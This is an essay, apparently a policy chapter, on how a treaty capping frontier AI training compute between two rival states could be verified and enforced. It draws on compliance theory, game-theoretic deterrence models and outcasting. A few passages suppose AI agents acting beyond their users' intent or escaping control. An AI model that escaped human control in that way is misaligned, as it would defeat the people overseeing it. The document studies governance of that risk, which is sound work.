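In *How Nations Behave* (1968), the American lawyer Louis Henkin wrote that almost all nations observe "almost all of their obligations almost all of the time". Harold Koh, reviewing Thomas Franck's *Fairness in International Law and Institutions* in 1997, thought that later research had largely confirmed this. Much of the evidence comes from routine matters. Raponi mentions postal services, telecommunications, banking, air navigation and the law of the sea, where states follow complicated rules every day.

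Henkin's claim that states usually comply with international law is a weak argument for relying on an AI treaty. Critics reply that states comply because most agreements require little of them. A high compliance rate is also less reassuring when a single breach can do great harm. A state that kept to the limit on 99 training runs and broke it on the hundredth would have an excellent record, but that one run might still produce the model the treaty was meant to prevent.

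*On Compliance* (1993), by Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, gives three reasons why states tend to comply with treaties. Officials follow established procedures because repeatedly reassessing whether each treaty is worth keeping would take a lot of time and effort. States negotiate treaties to suit their interests and seldom sign ones they intend to break. Officials also generally believe that they ought to keep agreements.

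On this account, states rarely cheat deliberately, and most breaches have other causes. The treaty may be ambiguous, the state may lack the money or expertise to carry it out, or the changes it requires may take years. The Chayeses therefore recommended managing compliance through reporting, consultation, technical help, dispute settlement and, where necessary, treaty revision. They thought sanctions were costly, rarely used and often ineffective.

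The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere illustrates this approach. It allowed underground tests unless they spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders, which some Soviet and American tests did. The two governments exchanged complaints and explanations, and neither treated the leaks as a reason to abandon the ban. They could be patient because the occasional leak didn't defeat the treaty's main purpose.

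Canfil (2026), in *Convergent Flexibility*, argues that trying to prevent breaches by removing as much ambiguity as possible can backfire with new technology. Some flexible wording invites disputes, but other flexible wording helps states agree on what a treaty means, even when the technology is unprecedented. A treaty that listed the training methods of 2026 in detail might be clear when A and B signed it and useless three years later. A rule about all the computation used to produce a model would probably last longer, even though it leaves more to interpretation.

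Franck put more weight on legitimacy. In *The Power of Legitimacy Among Nations* (1990), he argued that a rule exerts a "compliance pull" when its content is clear, recognised procedures and symbols lend it authority, it treats like cases alike, and it fits the wider rules on how states make law. A limit of 10²⁴ operations is clear enough, but it would be less consistent if A could keep a large model trained before the treaty while B could never build one.

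Koh thought these theories neglected what happens inside a state. His *The 1998 Frankel Lecture* distinguishes obeying international law from merely complying with it, and examines how states bring its rules into their domestic systems. In his theory, governments, companies, activists and courts first argue over what a rule means. If one reading prevails, it enters statutes, court decisions and official routines. A minister who then wants to break the rule has to overcome the ministry's lawyers and perhaps a judge.

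The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 shows how an agreement can bind a state without an enforcing body, even when the other party is a rival. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new reading of the treaty that would have permitted much wider testing of space-based missile defences. Senators who remembered what the executive had told them during ratification objected, and Congress funded only tests that fitted the traditional reading. The Clinton administration formally returned to that reading in 1993. No international body had ordered the United States to keep to it. But the treaty wasn't permanent, and the United States lawfully withdrew in 2002.

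### The reply from interest and power

Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner reject most of this view in *The Limits of International Law* (2005). They argue that states pursue their own interests and have no independent preference for obeying international law, and that apparent compliance falls into four patterns. An AI treaty could produce any of these patterns.

- *Coincidence of interest.* B stays below the limit because it has too few chips to pass it, or doesn't want a larger model anyway.
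- *Coordination.* A and B adopt the same method of counting operations because both gain from using one method, and neither gains by changing it alone.
- *Cooperation.* B would like to train a larger model but holds back because A would then do the same, leaving both worse off.
- *Coercion.* A threatens B with something worse than giving up the model, and B gives in.

In each case B might say that it is honouring its obligations. Goldsmith and Posner don't take such statements as evidence of motive, because governments can easily use legal language and an openly selfish government would find it harder to win support.

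This is a serious challenge to Franck and Koh, since the same conduct often fits both theories. If B holds back when it has both a legal duty and a selfish reason to, its restraint doesn't show which one led it to do so. But the challenge doesn't affect Hart's account of obligation. A person who repays a loan only to protect her credit rating still owed the money. Hart allowed that states, too, might accept rules out of long-term interest, habit or concern for others, and he thought none of these motives essential.

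The theory also doesn't support the claim that every agreement needs enforcement. States in the first two patterns keep the rules without anyone threatening them. *Treaty-Following AI* mentions one reason leading AI states might have an interest in doing so, which is the risk that AI agents will act beyond the intent or control of their users. If B's leaders believe that a larger model might escape their control, they have a reason to hold back regardless of what A does.

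The theory's greatest weakness is that it treats a state as a single actor with settled interests. In the missile treaty dispute, the president and Congress wanted different things, and the treaty gave the president's opponents an argument and a text to defend. One can call the outcome the American interest only after the dispute is over, and if "interest" can mean whatever a state ends up doing, the theory no longer predicts anything.

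Power may still explain why states accept the rules in the first place. Hakimi and Cogan (2025), in *The End of the U.S.-Backed International Order*, argue that international law has for decades depended on American power and will change as the order built on that power changes. Their argument suggests that habits formed in the late twentieth century may be a poor guide to a treaty between the United States and a rival of similar strength, though it doesn't imply that the United States coerced each act of compliance.

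### Which explanations could work for AI

An AI treaty would bind governments, but private companies train most frontier models, so a limit would apply to those companies only through national law. B's legislature would have to prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and give a regulator access to data centres. Companies would then have to calculate how much computation each large run would use before starting it, and an engineer who noticed a problem could report it.

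Koh's theory fits this situation best, and it doesn't require any foreign government to punish B. But it relies on coercion inside B, since a company that stands to earn billions from a larger model may ignore a rule that isn't backed by fines or criminal penalties. So an AI treaty might not need international enforcement, but it would probably need domestic enforcement.

The domestic route is much less reliable if B's own government wants the model. A defence ministry could run the project in secret, under an exemption that the courts never examine. Congress could protect the missile treaty because it controlled the budget and knew what the administration was planning. Domestic routines also take years to form, and companies may already be planning their next large run when the treaty enters into force.

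Management would help if B's regulator lacked staff or a register of chips, and it would be a sensible response to honest confusion about the three jobs. Its main problem is how long it can take. Four thousand chips running at the rate of an H100 would reach 10²⁴ operations in about a week. A six-month consultation might be adequate for a late report, but B could finish a prohibited model before the consultation ended.

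Legitimacy is a weaker safeguard. It might persuade officials and engineers who already have doubts, but it would probably not stop leaders who believed their country's security depended on the model. A also has little basis for relying on it, because A can't observe what B's officials really think.

Even governments that want to comply have to worry that others will cheat. Anthony D'Amato, a lawyer, argued that people mostly obey rules because they think the rules are right. Hathaway and Shapiro reply that people may be willing to do so only because they trust that cheats will be punished and that they themselves won't be "suckers". Good verification could give governments some of the same confidence.

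### A's decision about the building

Since the limit binds B even without a penalty, A can begin by asking B to explain the site and let inspectors in. If a private company has exceeded the limit, or B has misread the treaty, that may be enough to end the violation.

But A shouldn't rely on the obligation alone for its security. If B's leaders have secretly decided that a larger model is worth more to them than the treaty, consultation will mostly give them time to finish the model. The explanations of voluntary compliance are weakest in this case, which is the one A has most reason to fear.

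## The view that demanding agreements need enforcement to be kept

Henkin remarked that nations keep almost all of their obligations almost all of the time. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high but don't think this shows that treaties can do without enforcement. They argue that most treaties require states to do little more than they would have done anyway, so states comply without the threat of a penalty. A treaty that required much more would give its parties a much stronger reason to cheat.

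### What a high compliance rate can hide

Downs and colleagues explain the problem with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed music teaching. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and fifteen in a rival district that made no cuts. The orchestras in both districts make equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But orchestras that rarely rehearse can choose easier music, and those in her district may have switched from Mahler to Haydn.

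Governments seldom spend years negotiating rules that they expect states to keep breaking, so the treaties that exist aren't a fair sample of the treaties states could have made. The compliance rate would be high whether states would keep any treaty without enforcement or only sign treaties that need none.

To tell these possibilities apart, we have to look at how much the agreement demands. Downs and colleagues call this the depth of an agreement, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. The limit of 10²⁴ operations is very deep for A and B if their companies would otherwise train far larger models, but shallow for a country with no large data centres.

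Arms control history gives the argument some support. The 1972 interim agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze land-based missile launchers at the numbers each side already had or was building, and let both add missiles on submarines. In trade, enforcement became stronger as the rules became stricter. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling. When governments lowered trade barriers further and created the World Trade Organization, they removed this veto and made permission to retaliate almost automatic.

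Downs and colleagues are less convincing about cases that don't fit their claim that deep agreements need enforcement. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles eliminated a category of weapons but had no provision for penalties. They suggest that the treaty may be shallower than it looks, because the obvious comparison is with the behaviour of a Soviet political system that no longer exists. But the Soviet Union signed the treaty four years before it dissolved. They concede that some deep agreements need little enforcement, and that changes in technology, prices and ideas have helped cooperation more than penalties have, by making states less eager to cheat.

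### When cheating pays

The argument applies when states are in something like a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither cheated. Both will cheat if they meet only once, but if they expect to keep dealing with each other, each may hold back for fear of losing the other's cooperation.

Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two states that start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. As the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating rises faster than the benefit of the treaty. For a cut of 5%, each state can deter the other by threatening to suspend cooperation for two periods. For cuts above about 37%, even the threat of permanent suspension is not enough. The exact figures depend on the payoffs they chose, but in any game of this kind, some agreements will be too demanding for the threat of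 ending cooperation to deter cheating.

B has a further advantage in the AI case, because it can train in secret while A keeps its promise. Suppose B gets a payoff of R per period when both states comply. If B cheats, it gets T per period until A finds out, which takes k periods. The agreement then collapses for good, and B gets P per period. The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, measures how much B values a payoff in the next period compared with the same payoff now.

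Complying forever is worth R/(1 − d) to B. Cheating is worth T(1 − dᵏ)/(1 − d) before detection and Pdᵏ/(1 − d) afterwards. Complying is at least as good as cheating if R ≥ T(1 − dᵏ) + Pdᵏ, or equivalently if

dᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The right-hand side compares what B gains by cheating with what it loses once A catches it. The left-hand side is the weight B gives to what happens after it is caught, and this weight shrinks as detection takes longer.

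If d = 0.9, R = 3, P = 1 and B gets T = 5 from cheating, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. Since 0.9⁶ is about 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is about 0.48, A can deter B if it detects a violation within six periods. If a larger model were worth more to B, so that T = 10, the right-hand side would rise to 7/9, or about 0.78, and A would have to detect the violation within two periods.

A penalty can make up for some of this delay. If other states impose sanctions after detection that lower B's payoff from 1 to −4 per period, then with T = 10 the right-hand side is 7/14, or 0.5 again, so A has six periods as before. But a penalty can't replace detection altogether. If A never found out, B would receive T in every period, and the size of the penalty would make no difference.

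B's patience matters just as much. If d = 0.99, B would keep the agreement even with T = 10, no extra penalty, and a 25-period delay before A discovers a violation. A government that expects the AI race to end in a few years will be much less patient than one negotiating fishing quotas.

The Chayeses emphasize transparency, arguing that a high chance of discovery would discourage violations even without sanctions because violators could expect to gain less. In the calculation above, however, discovery deters B only because B's payoff then falls from T to P. If A discovered the training run and kept complying, B would keep everything it had gained. Downs and colleagues make a similar point about the naval limits of the 1920s, when American officials suspected some Japanese violations but domestic politics discouraged a response.

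Someone therefore has to respond, but it doesn't have to be an international body. Downs and colleagues suspect that the most effective enforcement is often decentralised. The response has to make B lose at least as much as B gained, which could be far more or far less than A lost.

### A lead that puts the violator out of reach

The calculation assumes that A can still hurt B after discovering the violation. Frontier AI might break that assumption. Suppose that after four periods of secret training, B has a model so capable that B can withstand sanctions, defend itself against attack and do without foreign chips. B then gets L in every later period, whatever A does.

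If A discovers the violation in the sixth period, B's payoff from cheating is [T(1 − d⁴) + Ld⁴]/(1 − d). A's penalty doesn't appear in this expression because B never incurs it. If T and L are both larger than R, B gains more by cheating than by complying, whether the fine is 5 or 5,000. A can deter B only by acting before the fourth period ends or by preventing B from assembling the chips.

Complete immunity is an extreme assumption, since even a state with a much better model would probably still need food, fuel and customers. But partial immunity also makes deterrence harder. In the earlier case, where T = 5 and A needs six periods to detect a violation, A needed no penalty to deter B. If B had a 50% chance of being immune by the time A detected the violation, and L = 5, A would need a penalty of about 3.5 per period. If the chance were 90%, A would need a penalty of about 34, because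 B would be so unlikely to face it.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a related result. It models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks. The game ends when AGI arrives. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, each state's threat to race forever once the other does can keep both cautious, provided that caution is better for them than racing in the meantime. If AGI may arrive soon, the threat deters much less, because the game could end before the punishment begins.

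Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes that states publicly agree to punish anyone who breaks an AI agreement, with a penalty larger than the violator's gain. The agreement would also specify how any future superintelligence should remedy the breach that created it. If this worked, B could not count on escaping punishment by winning, because its own system might impose it. But A would be relying on a system that B had trained, and B would have strong reason to train it to be loyal to B.

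### Who pays for punishment

So far A has punished B automatically. In practice A will decide what to do when the time comes, and may find that punishing B would hurt A as well. If B expects A to back down, the threat won't deter B.

The economist Scott Barrett argues that international agreements have to be self-enforcing because no higher authority can make states join or keep them. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) sets two requirements for such agreements. Each state must find it worthwhile to follow the agreement if the others do, and the states that are supposed to punish a violator must not prefer, as a group, to forgive it and start again. The threat to abandon a treaty forever fails the second requirement even with two countries, because once the punishment had begun, both would be better off negotiating a new treaty.

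Barrett considers a milder rule under which the violator makes amends by cooperating alone for a while. Suppose that when z countries cooperate, each of them gets 3z − 4 and every other country gets 3z. With two countries, both get 2 when they cooperate. If B cheats for one period, it gets 3 and A gets −1. B then has to cooperate alone for a period, which gives B −1 and A 3. B gets 2 over the two periods, but would have had 4 by complying. A prefers to insist on the punishment because it gets 3 that way, compared with 2 if it forgives B at once.

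With three countries and the same payoffs, the threat no longer works. Each country gets 5 when all three cooperate. If B cheats and then makes amends alone, A and C get 3 each while they wait. They would rather forgive B immediately and go back to 5. B can predict this, so the threat of punishment doesn't deter it.

The two countries in the example can punish each other credibly because the one that punishes gains from doing so. This would help a treaty whose main parties were the United States and China, but it depends on what A thinks of larger models. In Barrett's game, A benefits when it punishes B by ceasing to cooperate. If A signed the AI treaty because it believes that large models are dangerous, training one itself while B waits would leave A worse off. A would need a penalty that it was willing to impose, such as an end to chip sales, and even that would cost A's own companies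 money.

Barrett thinks the dispute between the Chayeses and Downs and colleagues leaves out the difference between breaking a treaty and refusing to join it. A state that joins may feel bound to comply, but no norm requires it to join. He gives an example in which states fail to cooperate fully even if the Chayeses are right and every state keeps every treaty it signs. With the payoffs above and five countries, only two sign. Those two get 2 each, while the three outsiders get 6 each. An outsider that joined would get only 5, so it stays out.

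More generally, the larger the total gains from cooperation in Barrett's model, the fewer countries can sustain it fully. When cooperation is very valuable, the remaining members would rather keep cooperating without a defector than stop, so they can't credibly threaten to stop. The model deals with benefits that nobody can be excluded from, such as a stable climate. It leaves out threats to exclude outsiders, such as a coalition's threat to refuse to sell them chips.

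Penalties can also help persuade states to join an agreement. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to threaten throttling to get a mutual one. Such a threat would help bring about a treaty, even one that needed no penalties once both countries had joined. But a government that signed only under pressure might be more tempted to cheat later.

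Barrett also concludes that a treaty able to deter states from leaving can deter them from cheating without further measures, because the worst a cheating state can do is behave as if it had left. This argument works only when states can see what the others are doing, so it doesn't apply well to AI. If B withdraws openly, A can resume training the same day, but if B cheats in secret, A keeps holding back and B gains more than it could by leaving.

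### Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma

All of this matters only if B wants to cheat. Some analysts do treat the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a one-shot version of the game in which the two countries end up sabotaging each other, even though cooperation would give them the most economic growth.

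Babic and Wong (2026) think the race looks more like a stag hunt. In that game, hunters can catch a stag only if they all take part, but each can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who expects the others to help has no reason to leave for a rabbit, but he may still leave if he doubts them. If Babic and Wong are right, A and B each mainly need assurance that the other is complying, and verification could provide much of it.

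Abraham and colleagues work out when each description fits. In their one-shot model, two countries choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and accelerating at the expense of safety. A country that accelerates alone is more likely to finish first, but its haste harms both. Suppose acceleration raises its chance of winning from 50% to 70%, and finishing first is worth 8 more than finishing second. The expected gain from accelerating is then 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. If the harm to each country is below 1.6, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is higher, neither wants to accelerate alone.

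Mutual acceleration remains stable even when the shared harm is very large. In the model, once country B accelerates, both countries suffer the full harm whatever country A does, so A may as well accelerate too and improve its chance of winning. Fear of a catastrophe can therefore make restraint possible, but it doesn't guarantee it.

### The moratorium model

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, go further and find conditions under which a state would pause even if its rival kept racing. In their model, two states choose once, at the same time, whether to pause or race to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every economically relevant domain. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that harms both states. A state that pauses is less likely to win, but if it does, its system will be completely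 safe.

A safe victory is worth 1 in their model. A state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − W, so W = 1 means that the winner takes everything. C is the cost of catastrophe measured against the value of a safe victory, and it can be greater than 1. The model also includes any difference in the two states' capabilities and their uncertainty about what building superintelligence would take, written σ. For two equally capable states, the formulas give these results:

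| Assumptions | Both race | Either outcome is stable | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 2.2 | C above 2.2 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 5.9 | C above 5.9 |

In the middle range, as in the stag hunt, each state will pause if it expects the other to pause and race if it expects the other to race. Above that range, neither state needs assurance, because each would rather let its rival win than add to the risk. Greater uncertainty and a smaller prize both make a pause easier to sustain.

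The result can differ when one state is ahead. Suppose W = 1, σ = 0.1, and the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both states make the same choice. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake it. A treaty between them would need enforcement only against the laggard.

The model shows that a state could refuse to race out of pure self-interest, but several of its assumptions favour a pause. Its pause is temporary and ends with one of the two states building a perfectly safe superintelligence. The treaty between A and B offers no such outcome, so B would give up more by complying. B also has options between an all-out race and a full stop. It might be terrified of superintelligence and still train a model slightly above 10²⁴ operations, expecting a useful advantage and very little extra danger.

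Roussel and colleagues argue that governments now see losing control of AI as a worse outcome than they once did, citing opinion polls, statements by leading researchers and the safety institutes that several governments founded. They conclude that the conditions for a stable pause may be closer to being met than people assume. This evidence is fairly weak, because founding an institute is a much smaller sacrifice for a government than giving up a lead. Kratsios told the Security Council in September 2026 that worries about control were no reason to pause, which suggests that his government did not place C above 8.9.

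The legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026) make the less conditional claim, in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they add that the development and deployment of frontier systems can be constrained in ways that others can verify and independently audit. Verification would matter most if the two countries were in the middle range of the moratorium model, where each wants to hold back only if the other does. If both were above that range, they would hold back without checking.

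### What A doesn't know about B

Together, these models imply that the case for enforcement depends largely on how dangerous B thinks a larger AI model would be. Fear of losing control of it lowers T, the payoff from cheating. If T is no higher than R, B has no reason to cheat, however long detection would take, and even a very deep agreement needs no penalty. If B thinks its engineers can control the model, T stays high and the warning from Downs and colleagues applies in full.

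A and B may also disagree about the danger. Suppose they are equally capable, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, but A puts C at 10 and B puts it at 1. A will then pause and B will race, whatever the other does. A can't easily find out what B believes, because a government planning to cheat would claim to have the same fears as one that meant to comply. So A has reason to want penalties in the treaty even if B's leaders say they would never want to build such a model.

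## The view that states can enforce agreements without a central body

If a treaty includes penalties, someone has to apply them. Hathaway and Shapiro think other states are usually enough. In their account, states enforce a great deal of international law by denying violators the benefits of cooperation, which they call outcasting. Critics often assume instead that penalties require a body with power over the governments in the treaty.

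### Enforcement chains

In Hathaway and Shapiro's parking example, the duty to pay the meter is a *conduct rule*. The duty to pay the fine is a *primary enforcement rule*, because it applies to the person who broke the conduct rule. A *secondary enforcement rule* requires or permits other people, such as the police who seize the car, to harm the violator or stop helping them. The sequence of rules is called an enforcement chain.

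In the AI treaty, the limit of 10²⁴ operations would be the conduct rule. A duty on B to delete an illegal model would be a primary enforcement rule, and a clause letting other states stop selling chips to B would be a secondary one. The last rule in such a series does not have to be enforced by a central body.

In medieval Iceland, which had courts but no public prosecutors, a victim had to bring the case himself. For a petty offence, the court fined the defendant three marks. If he didn't pay, he became a lesser outlaw, which meant losing his property and leaving the country for three years. If he stayed, he became a full outlaw, whom anyone could kill. The man who had won the case had to kill him, and another outlaw could earn a pardon by killing three other outlaws. Anyone who sheltered an outlaw risked outlawry too. Even without the threat of death, losing the help of one's neighbours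 was frightening on a cold island with few resources.

The medieval Church had an elaborate system of courts but mostly could not use force itself. Under minor excommunication, priests refused the offender the sacraments. Under major excommunication, nobody was allowed to talk, eat or do business with him. If that failed, the Church could turn to secular rulers, but like any legal system that relies on outsiders for enforcement, it risked being refused. In England, a bishop could have the royal chancery order the offender's imprisonment after forty days. Louis IX of France refused to cooperate because he thought doing so would cause grave injustice.

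Hathaway and Shapiro call outcasting *internal* when an institution's own officials withhold the benefit, as Church officials did in minor excommunication, and *external* when others withhold it, as lay people did in major excommunication. The World Health Organization uses the internal kind when it suspends the vote of a member that hasn't paid its dues. The postal treaties provide for the external kind by allowing other countries' postal services to stop exchanging mail with a country that obstructs foreign mail in transit. Under an AI treaty, an international agency might take away a violator's vote, or other states might stop selling it chips, which it would probably mind much more.

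### Five ways in which outcasting varies

External outcasting takes many forms, which Hathaway and Shapiro classify by five choices.

| Choice | One option | The alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Do states have to take part? | A member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) may retaliate but need not | All UN members had to apply sanctions to Libya from 1992 |
| Does someone have to rule on the breach first? | A WTO member needs a ruling before it retaliates | A state taking countermeasures judges the breach itself |
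| Do states withhold the same kind of benefit that the violator denied them? | Postal services stop carrying the offender's mail | The Council of Europe can expel a state that tortures people |
| Does the response have to match the harm? | Countermeasures must be proportional | UN economic sanctions need not be |
| Who may respond? | Only an injured member may retaliate in the WTO | All members of the postal union may stop carrying the offender's mail |

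In the simplest form, the injured state may respond in kind and in proportion, without anyone's approval. This suits an agreement on landing rights, since A can ground B's airlines if B grounds A's. States have reasons to use other forms in other cases. If withholding a benefit badly hurts the states that do it, they may all decline to take part unless the treaty requires them to. If one state's response is too weak to matter, others have to join in. If states would welcome an excuse to stop cooperating, requiring a ruling first makes false accusations less useful. The five choices allow 32 combinations, and Hathaway and Shapiro found real examples of eight.

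An AI treaty would probably need much more than the simplest form of enforcement. If state A fears large models, it can't usefully respond to state B's violation by training one itself. A's own AI companies might welcome an accusation against B because it could free them from the limit, so there is a good case for requiring a ruling on whether B broke the treaty. A also could not cut off B's supply of chips without help from the other states that make them. Those states would lose sales, so the treaty might have to oblige them to help. Hathaway and Shapiro put mandatory UN sanctions and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer in this most demanding category.

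States can carry out every penalty themselves and still depend on a central body to order it. The Security Council used no staff of its own to enforce the sanctions on Libya, but it ordered every member to apply them, which makes it an enforcing body. The WTO only permits an injured member to retaliate. The more a treaty obliges third states to join in, the more it needs a central body. Sanctions can also take years to work. Libya handed over the two suspects in the Lockerbie bombing in 1999, seven years after the sanctions began.

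### Retaliation in the World Trade Organization

Suppose A and B are WTO members and B breaks the rules by raising its tariff on A's steel. A must first ask B for consultations. If these don't settle the dispute within 60 days, A can have a panel of experts hear the case, and the loser can appeal, although the appeal stage has not functioned since 2019. If A wins, B gets a reasonable period to change its law, normally up to 15 months.

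If B does nothing and the two sides can't agree on compensation, A may ask for permission to retaliate. The members grant it unless all of them, including A, oppose it. B can have an arbitrator check the amount of retaliation, which must be equivalent to the trade A is losing. If A is losing $100 million a year, it may withdraw trade concessions worth the same amount, usually by raising tariffs on B's goods, until B complies. The WTO's role is to decide whether the retaliation is lawful.

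Two features of this procedure would be dangerous in an AI treaty. It is slow, which is tolerable for steel because each month of delay costs A about the same amount. The retaliation also covers only continuing losses, so B faces no penalty for the harm it did before the deadline. If the AI treaty copied these rules, B could finish an illegal model during the hearings, stop training when it lost the case, and keep the model without penalty. The treaty would have to let A act before a final ruling and require B to give up what it had gained.

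Retaliation also works badly for small countries. Antigua won a WTO case against the United States over restrictions on internet gambling. It asked for permission to retaliate by more than $3 billion a year, but the arbitrator allowed $21 million. Antigua could retaliate by suspending American intellectual property rights, which would hurt its own consumers less than tariffs would. But when Hathaway and Shapiro wrote in 2011, it had not done so. The United States supplied 58.2% of Antigua's imports and provided for the region's security, so Antigua had much more to lose from a quarrel.

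### What A could do without a penalty clause

Even if the AI treaty said nothing about breaches, general international law would give A some options. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, a state may suspend or end a two-party treaty if the other party commits a *material breach*, which includes violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. Training above the limit would clearly qualify, but a late report on chip stocks probably wouldn't.

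If a state commits a material breach of a treaty with more than two parties, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets the other parties agree unanimously to suspend or end it, either for everyone or only in their relations with that state. A party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the state in breach. Any other party may suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position, a rule the drafters meant for treaties such as disarmament agreements. An agreement to limit frontier AI seems to be a good example of such a treaty. The convention generally requires three months' notice, except in cases of special urgency.

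Article 60 releases A from its promise but does not stop B's breach. To do that, A may take *countermeasures*, which are acts that would normally break A's obligations to B but are lawful as a response to B's breach. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, A may use them to make B stop and repair the harm, but not to punish B. They must be proportional and may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights. Except in urgent cases, A must first call on B to comply and offer to negotiate. A must end them once B has met its obligations, and suspend them if the breach has stopped and a tribunal with power to bind both sides is hearing the case.

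A 1978 dispute shows how this works. An American airline flew passengers from the United States to London and moved them to a smaller plane for Paris. France said the change of planes violated an air services agreement and refused to let the passengers off. In response, the United States ordered French airlines to file their flight schedules, partly suspending their rights under the agreement. It lifted the order when the two governments agreed to arbitration. The Commission later treated the response as proportional because it concerned the same field and routes.

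Hathaway and Shapiro describe countermeasures as responses in kind, but the Commission's articles don't require this. A could answer an illegal training run by suspending B's landing rights under a separate treaty, provided the response was proportional. But if the building turned out to hold only existing models, as B says, A would itself have broken the law.

Halting chip sales may not need this justification. Unless A has promised to sell B chips, it can stop selling them. Lawyers call such an unfriendly but lawful act *retorsion*. The halt would harm B equally either way. But if a clause linked the halt to a breach, B would know in advance what it would lose by cheating, and could end the halt by complying. The clause would also make the halt legal enforcement in Kleinfeld's sense.

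### Reciprocity, retaliation and reputation

Andrew Guzman, an American legal scholar, explains in *How International Law Works* (2008) why the prospect of such responses might deter a breach. *Reciprocity* means that other states stop complying because compliance no longer serves their interests, so they lose nothing by stopping. *Retaliation* is a punishment that also harms the state imposing it, which may accept that harm to look tough to future violators. *Reputation* is how far other governments expect a state to keep its legal promises, judging by its past conduct. A state with a poor reputation has to offer more to get the same agreement, or can't get it at all.

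All three fit into the earlier deterrence calculation, in which B gets 3 per period by complying, 10 while it cheats unnoticed and 1 after A finds out. The fall from 3 to 1 reflects reciprocity, because A stops cooperating. Sanctions would add retaliation. If there are no sanctions but other governments' distrust lowers B's payoff from its other agreements by 1 per period, B's total payoff after discovery is 0, and the minimum dᵏ needed to deter cheating falls from 7/9 to 7/10. With d = 0.9, A then has three periods to detect the violation instead of two.

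Even this modest improvement may be overestimated, because governments might distrust B on AI and still trust it on tariffs. Guzman himself argued in a 2002 article that international law probably has the least influence where the stakes are highest, and gave arms agreements as an example.

### Where outcasting fails

Hathaway and Shapiro concede that outcasting works only if there are benefits to withhold. When they wrote, many countries had already imposed extensive sanctions on Burma and so had little left to withhold from it. In Opinio Juris' *Comment on Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro Outcasting*, Miguel Maduro, a scholar of European Union law, thinks outcasting's power comes more from states' dependence on one another than from the benefits that treaties create, and he expects it to grow as states become more interdependent. By the same reasoning, an AI treaty becomes harder to enforce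 by outcasting as the United States and China become less dependent on each other's technology.

Outcasting also favours powerful states, as Antigua found. Hathaway and Shapiro explain that the more a state contributes to a regime, the more its other members lose by excluding it. Bass (2011), in *Gary Bass Responds to Hathaway and Shapiro on Outcasting*, gave the example of China, which was deeply involved in the world economy but too strong for others to exclude easily. He added that some Chinese nationalists expected China to decide one day who became an outcast. China came closer to doing so in 2025, when it put pressure on American manufacturers by restricting exports of rare earths, most of which it refines.

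Maduro sees this unevenness as more than a practical problem. Few people would want to live in a country where the punishment for a crime depended on how much the neighbours would lose by shunning the criminal. Opinio Juris' *Outcasting as Inclusion and Exclusion* adds a historical reason for suspicion: early European jurists excluded non-European peoples from the community of nations and so helped to justify colonising them. States without an AI industry may see a club of chip-making countries as a similar form of exclusion.

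Finally, outcasting is non-violent, and an outcast may ignore it. Under the main treaty on pollution from ships, a port must forbid a substandard tanker to sail until its owner repairs it. If the crew sails anyway, the port may need force to stop it. Hathaway and Shapiro distinguish between two kinds of benefit. When a benefit depends on what the outcasters do, such as buying the outcast's goods, they can end it by doing nothing. When the benefit is permission for the outcast to act, they may need force to take it away. A ban on using chips that B already owns takes away permission, so it may require force.

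Summarising their argument, Hathaway and Shapiro write that exclusion can motivate states as strongly as physical force, and sometimes more strongly. But describing a mechanism doesn't show that it works. Kleinfeld argues in *Enforcement and the Concept of Law* that their article shows only how international law is enforced if it is enforced at all. Most sceptics accept that the WTO has a procedure for retaliation but doubt that such procedures make powerful states do what they otherwise wouldn't.

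For AI, the main doubt is whether the United States or China could lose anything it would badly miss. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that the two countries could make a pact without trusting each other, so long as cheating was detectable and its consequences were serious enough to make compliance the rational choice. At least three designs might create such consequences.

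### Markets and chips for certified states

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than companies. It would check whether a state's regulation of AI met international standards. Other states would then ban imports from uncertified states of goods whose supply chains involved AI, and could also refuse to export specialised hardware to those states. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* says the model comes from bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits how governments supervise airlines.

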